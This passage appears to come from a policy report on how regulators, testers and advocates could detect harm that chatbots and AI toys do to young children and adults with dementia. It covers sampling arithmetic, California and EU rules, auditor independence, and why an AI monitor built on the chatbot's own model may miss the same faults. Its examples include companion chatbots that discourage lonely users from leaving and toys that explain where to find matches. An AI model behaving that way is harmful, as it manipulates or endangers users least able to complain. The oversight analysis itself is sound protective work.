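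Chatbots can leave much better records than guardians do. Neglect by a guardian often leaves no trace on paper, but a chatbot does its harm in words, and software can log every one of them. The log still won't show what the user did next, such as skipping her medicine.

A fault in one teddy bear is also probably in every other bear running the same software, whereas one guardian's theft reveals little about the next guardian. Testers could therefore learn a lot from buying one bear, and a single correction can reach all of them. The exceptions are systems that remember earlier conversations or change with an update, so a test result applies to one version on one date.

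The harm from an AI system may also be a mistake, whereas Ayudando's managers knew they were stealing and forged statements to hide it. A toymaker gains nothing when its toy bear explains where to find matches, and will often be glad to be told of the problem. But other harms are profitable. An AI companion that discourages a lonely user from leaving keeps her using the product, and the families suing over nH Predict allege that wrongful refusals saved the insurer money. In those cases the provider has a reason not to look for harm, as a dishonest guardian does.

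### Six ways to find the harm

Each of the following mechanisms depends on a different person noticing, and each can fail if nobody has to act on the report.

| Mechanism | Who notices | Who receives the report | Who must act | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random review of conversations | Readers from an outside body | The regulator and the provider | The provider, under orders from the regulator if necessary | No known trial with these users |
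| Testers posing as users | Researchers or simulated users | The provider, retailers and the public | The provider or retailer | Toys improved after tests, with exceptions |
| Trusted contact | The provider's software | Someone the user or a court has named | The contact, who can call a protection agency | Untested for adults with dementia |
| Staff whistleblowing | Employees, contractors or care workers | The regulator | The regulator | An EU channel exists; its results are unknown |
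| Public flaw reports | Researchers, parents or nurses | The developer and other companies with the same fault | Every company that receives the report | Established in software security, newer in AI |
| Access for advocates | A lawyer or visitor who meets the user | A court, regulator or protection agency | The same body | Used in institutions, untested on chatbot logs |

In a random review, the outside body would draw the sample itself from the complete log. If the company chose the conversations, the review would have the same weakness as an audit that relies on the guardian's copies of bank statements. To check that the log was complete, the reviewers could hold some conversations with the system beforehand and look for them in the log. They would read the conversations with names removed. The Dutch researchers who questioned adolescents anonymously could not act on the answers, but a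 company could keep a key linking each conversation to an account. If two reviewers agreed that someone was in danger, the company could release the key to a child or adult protection agency.

Testers don't need access to anyone's conversations, and software can now play the user. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated teenagers in scenarios that clinicians wrote and reviewed. The clinicians chose what to vary in each scenario: how much the teenager reveals, whether she accepts an offer of help, or how she responds when the chatbot sets a limit. The simulator writes each message in response to the chatbot's last reply, for up to 20 exchanges. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) simulates a child who tests boundaries over several turns, with at most two tactics at a time and none of the phrases adults use to get around safeguards. When the chatbot answers safely, the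 child asks a natural follow-up question to see whether it keeps to its limits.

Somebody then has to judge the replies. In *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), professionals who work with 8- to 18-year-olds read two possible chatbot replies to an invented message from a young person. They explained how they would have answered, and whether each reply would leave the child better off, worse off or much the same. Asking how a reply affects the child is better than asking whether the chatbot refused, since a refusal can leave a frightened child with nobody to talk to. All three projects concern children or teenagers, so a simulated woman with dementia would need her own scenarios, written with people who know how such conversations go. Twenty exchanges may also be too few to reveal faults like the panda's, which appeared after half an hour.

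A trusted contact is the mechanism most vulnerable to a bad carer. If Ruth's nephew from the earlier example gave her a companion chatbot, he would probably name himself as the contact, as he might at her bank. A court could name someone else when it appoints the guardian. The provider's software also has to detect the danger before it can alert the contact.

Employees can see things that no single conversation reveals, such as an internal rule or a decision to ignore a warning. A care worker can see a resident become distressed each time she uses a tablet. Alison Taylor's experience in Gwynedd suggests that both groups need to be able to report to someone who did not buy or build the system.

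*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adapting methods from software security so that people outside a company can report flaws in its AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules, developers would run broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for good-faith testing, and a shared system would send each report to every company the flaw might affect. Legal protection matters because a company's terms of use may forbid the testing that reveals a fault, and the company can close a tester's account. Sharing reports would help with toys, because a fault in the language model in one toy bear may affect other toymakers' products. Parents would also need a simpler form than researchers do.

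Unlike the others, an advocate can sit with the user, watch her use the system and then read the log. Legislators could extend the rights that Protection and Advocacy lawyers already have in institutions to chatbot logs, including those on a developer's servers. The visit might also uncover abuse by the carer, if the ward has been telling the chatbot about him.

### How many conversations to read

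If a share *p* of conversations is harmful and reviewers read *n* of them at random, the chance that they read no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers read 3,000, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so they have about a 95% chance of reading at least one harmful conversation.

Reviewers also have to recognise harm when they read it. For example, a chatbot might agree every morning when a woman with dementia says her late husband will be home soon. Some reviewers would think this kind and others cruel. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful conversations, the share in which they can detect harm drops to one in 2,000, and they need to read about 6,000 conversations.

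These samples are large enough to find a problem but too small to measure its rate precisely. A reviewer who found three harmful conversations in 3,000 could say only that the true rate was probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per 1,000. Finding none would suggest a rate below about 1 per 1,000, provided the reviewer would have recognised the harm.

The numbers are very different when only a small group suffers the harm. Suppose people with dementia account for one in every 1,000 conversations on a service, and one in 50 of theirs is harmful. Across the whole service, this harm occurs in one conversation in 50,000.

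| Conversations to sample from | Number to read for a 95% chance of including a harmful one |
|---|---|
| All users | About 150,000 |
| Users with dementia only | About 150 |
| Users flagged by an imperfect detector | About 1,800 |

A general sample of 3,000 conversations would include about three with people who have dementia and would have only a 6% chance of including a harmful one, so the company could truthfully announce that outside reviewers had found nothing.

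Reviewers can sample these users only if they can identify them. This is already partly possible for teenagers. OpenAI estimates which users are under 18 and moves them to a separate version of ChatGPT, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. No similar flag seems to exist for users with dementia. A care home could tell reviewers which accounts its residents use, and reviewers could include everyone who uses a companion robot sold for dementia care. On a general chatbot, they would have to guess from the way people write.

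That guess doesn't need to be very good. The last row of the table assumes a detector that selects 90% of the conversations with people who have dementia and wrongly selects 1% of everyone else's. About 92% of the conversations it selects would be with people who don't have dementia. Even so, reviewers would need to read about 1,800 conversations instead of 150,000. They would never see the 10% of conversations with people who have dementia that the detector missed, and those people might have different problems from the ones it found.

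The formula also treats each conversation as a separate draw. If harm builds up over weeks, each conversation may look fine on its own. Reviewers should then sample people rather than conversations and read several weeks of each person's conversations, which takes longer and intrudes more on their privacy.

### Which current rules reach these users

Few of the rules now in force or on their way would make anyone look at conversations with these users.

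| Rule | Date in force | Small children | Adults who cannot complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: chatbots must disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but a toddler can't use the notice | Yes, but someone with dementia may forget it |
| EU: whistleblower protection for AI Act reports | 2 August 2026 | Through staff | Through staff |
| EU: duties on high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 inside products | Possibly some toys | Some systems that decide on public benefits |
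| California, New York and Illinois: laws on frontier AI | January 2026 in California, January 2027 in the others; Illinois audits from January 2028 | Only for the most severe harms | Only for the most severe harms |
| California: main duties for companion chatbots | 1 July 2027 | Yes | Only if the operator extends them to everyone |
| California: state complaints channel | By 1 January 2028 | Yes | Apparently |
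| California: child safety audits and the register of AI auditors | By 1 January 2029 | Yes, but smaller companies are exempt until 2032 | No |

California's Adam's Law, signed on 10 September 2026, comes closest. It applies to companion chatbots, which National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) describes as systems that respond in a human-like way and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Operators must assess risks to children before launch and let third parties, such as a teacher or an aunt, report incidents to them. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), opens the Attorney General's complaints channel to "consumers" with no age limit, so a daughter could apparently use it to complain about her mother's chatbot. But the penalties are for violations that affect children.

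An operator that doesn't determine users' ages must give most of the child protections to everyone. An adult with dementia could then benefit from the ban on simulated romance, which might have helped the New Jersey man who set out to meet a Meta chatbot. Adults lose these protections once the operator starts checking ages. The law also measures psychological harm to children by its effect on "a reasonable child", a poor standard for a child with a severe intellectual disability who takes everything literally.

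The law's alert requirement is also weak for the youngest children. When an operator concludes that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's, or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It can choose the crisis line alone, which is little help to a child too young to explain herself on the phone. The operator must not rely on the parental alert when that would risk serious harm to the child. This is a sensible precaution in case the parent is abusive, but the law names no other adult for the operator to tell.

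Auditors will check whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them. They have a right to the documents they reasonably need, but the law does not explicitly require them to read a random sample of conversations, and the operator may restrict their note-taking and make them work on its premises. This is closer to reading a guardian's own accounting than to asking the bank for statements. The Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause. A California Legislature analysis of the bill as it stood in June shows that an earlier version required annual audits and sent the full report to the Attorney General, who could share it with qualified researchers. The final law requires an audit every two years and has no provision for sharing the report with researchers.

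Small companies made most of the toys that failed outside tests, and operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* (2026) describes a separate California measure, a four-year ban on making or selling toys with chatbots for children under 16. The ban prevents the harm more surely than any audit would, at least for toys sold in California.

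An older California law requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for handling suicidal conversations with users of any age. Operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention (Levi, McTigue and Slawe, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting*, 2025), but they can report only the cases they have noticed.

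Europe's rules on serious incidents have a similar limit. They require providers of high-risk AI systems to report them to the authorities. Software like the Arkansas algorithm is probably high-risk under the Act, but an ordinary companion chatbot probably is not. The European Commission expected these rules to apply from August 2026, but a later amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to the dates in the table, according to HumanXAI (2026). The reporting rules seem unlikely to have much effect before then.

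The EU's channels for outsiders and staff are more promising. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, any person or organisation can complain to the Commission's AI Office, though only about systems that the Office alone is responsible for. A relative could complain without having been harmed. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, whistleblowers get a reply within 14 working days on whether the Office can handle the case, and normally hear about follow-up within three months. Koivula and Koch note that legal protection extends to contractors, suppliers and former workers. It covers people who learn of a violation through their work, which probably includes a care worker but not a relative.

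MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that all three American laws on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful general models, focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and give individuals no right to sue. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. But the auditor will check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*. A developer could therefore pass every year with a framework that doesn't mention people with dementia.

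In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the chatbot Claude, voluntarily committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. By mid-October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic and access to many of its internal systems. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data remained off limits. Under these terms, METR can examine how Anthropic handles incidents but can't do the random review described above.

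### Objections and the best replies

Reading what someone tells an AI companion she thinks of as a friend is a serious intrusion, and a user with advanced dementia can't consent to it. Reviewers can limit the intrusion by reading only a small sample. On a service with ten million conversations a month, reading 6,000 would cover 0.06% of them. Reviewers could also work on the company's premises, take no copies and use what they read for nothing else. Removing names won't always hide a user's identity, since a confused person may repeat her address. Asking guardians for permission would let a bad guardian refuse, so reviewers would need a way to override his refusal, like the one P&As already have. Because testers don't intrude on anyone, it makes sense to use them for every fault they can find and to read real conversations only for the rest.

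False alarms would greatly outnumber real ones. If reviewers read 6,000 conversations, six of them harmful, and recognise half of those six but wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will flag three harmful conversations and about 60 harmless ones. That ratio is worse than for complaints about guardians, though investigators fail to confirm most of those too. But a mistaken flag does much less harm when the only consequence is that a second person reads the conversation. Rereading all 63 would take about ten hours, at ten minutes each. The threshold should be higher for calling a family or sending someone to the user's home, because a mistake there can frighten the user or deprive her of a companion she values.

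Start-ups object to the cost. A California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysis of a companion bill records that an industry group complained of disproportionate costs, while a children's institute thought the bill did too little. Reviewing 6,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, about as long as 125 of Minnesota's conservator audits. That expense is modest for a service with millions of users but could be ruinous for a small toymaker. Sampling only the vulnerable group is far cheaper. Developers could also pay to test the model that many toys share, but somebody would still have to test each finished toy, because the toymaker's own settings can undo the developer's safeguards.

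An auditor who depends on the audited company for work has a reason to be lenient, and California's new laws don't remove it. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) describes a separate scheme in which the state will designate expert assessors. Companies don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law that creates the auditor register bars auditors from taking a job with a company while auditing it, and from working where a conflict of interest would impair their judgment. Auditors can't work without registering from January 2029, but the first child safety audits are due by the same date. An audit finished in 2028 may therefore not be covered by the detailed independence rules, although Adam's Law still requires an independent auditor.

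A stronger remedy would be for the state to assign auditors at random from the register and pay them from industry fees. This is untested for AI and would work only if there were enough competent auditors. In the meantime, it helps if evaluators have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can make narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Both would also help an evaluator looking for harm to children.

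Companies may prefer to have an AI system read all the private conversations, which would be cheap and would expose them to fewer strangers. But a monitor built on the same model as the chatbot, or trained on similar material, may miss the same problems. If a chatbot treats endless agreement as kindness, its monitor may do so too. Using a different developer's model should help somewhat, but the two models' mistakes may still not be independent.

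Outside reviewers can test a monitor by planting harmful conversations written by clinicians. If it catches all of 300, its true miss rate for conversations of that kind is probably below 1%. Planted conversations contain only the harms that somebody thought of, so people also need to read some of the conversations the monitor passes as safe. Even a good monitor's misses take a lot of reading to find. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful and the monitor caught 90% of them, the other 100 would be scattered among nearly a million passed as safe. Reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of the passed conversations, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one harmful one, which is another reason to concentrate on the users least able to complain.
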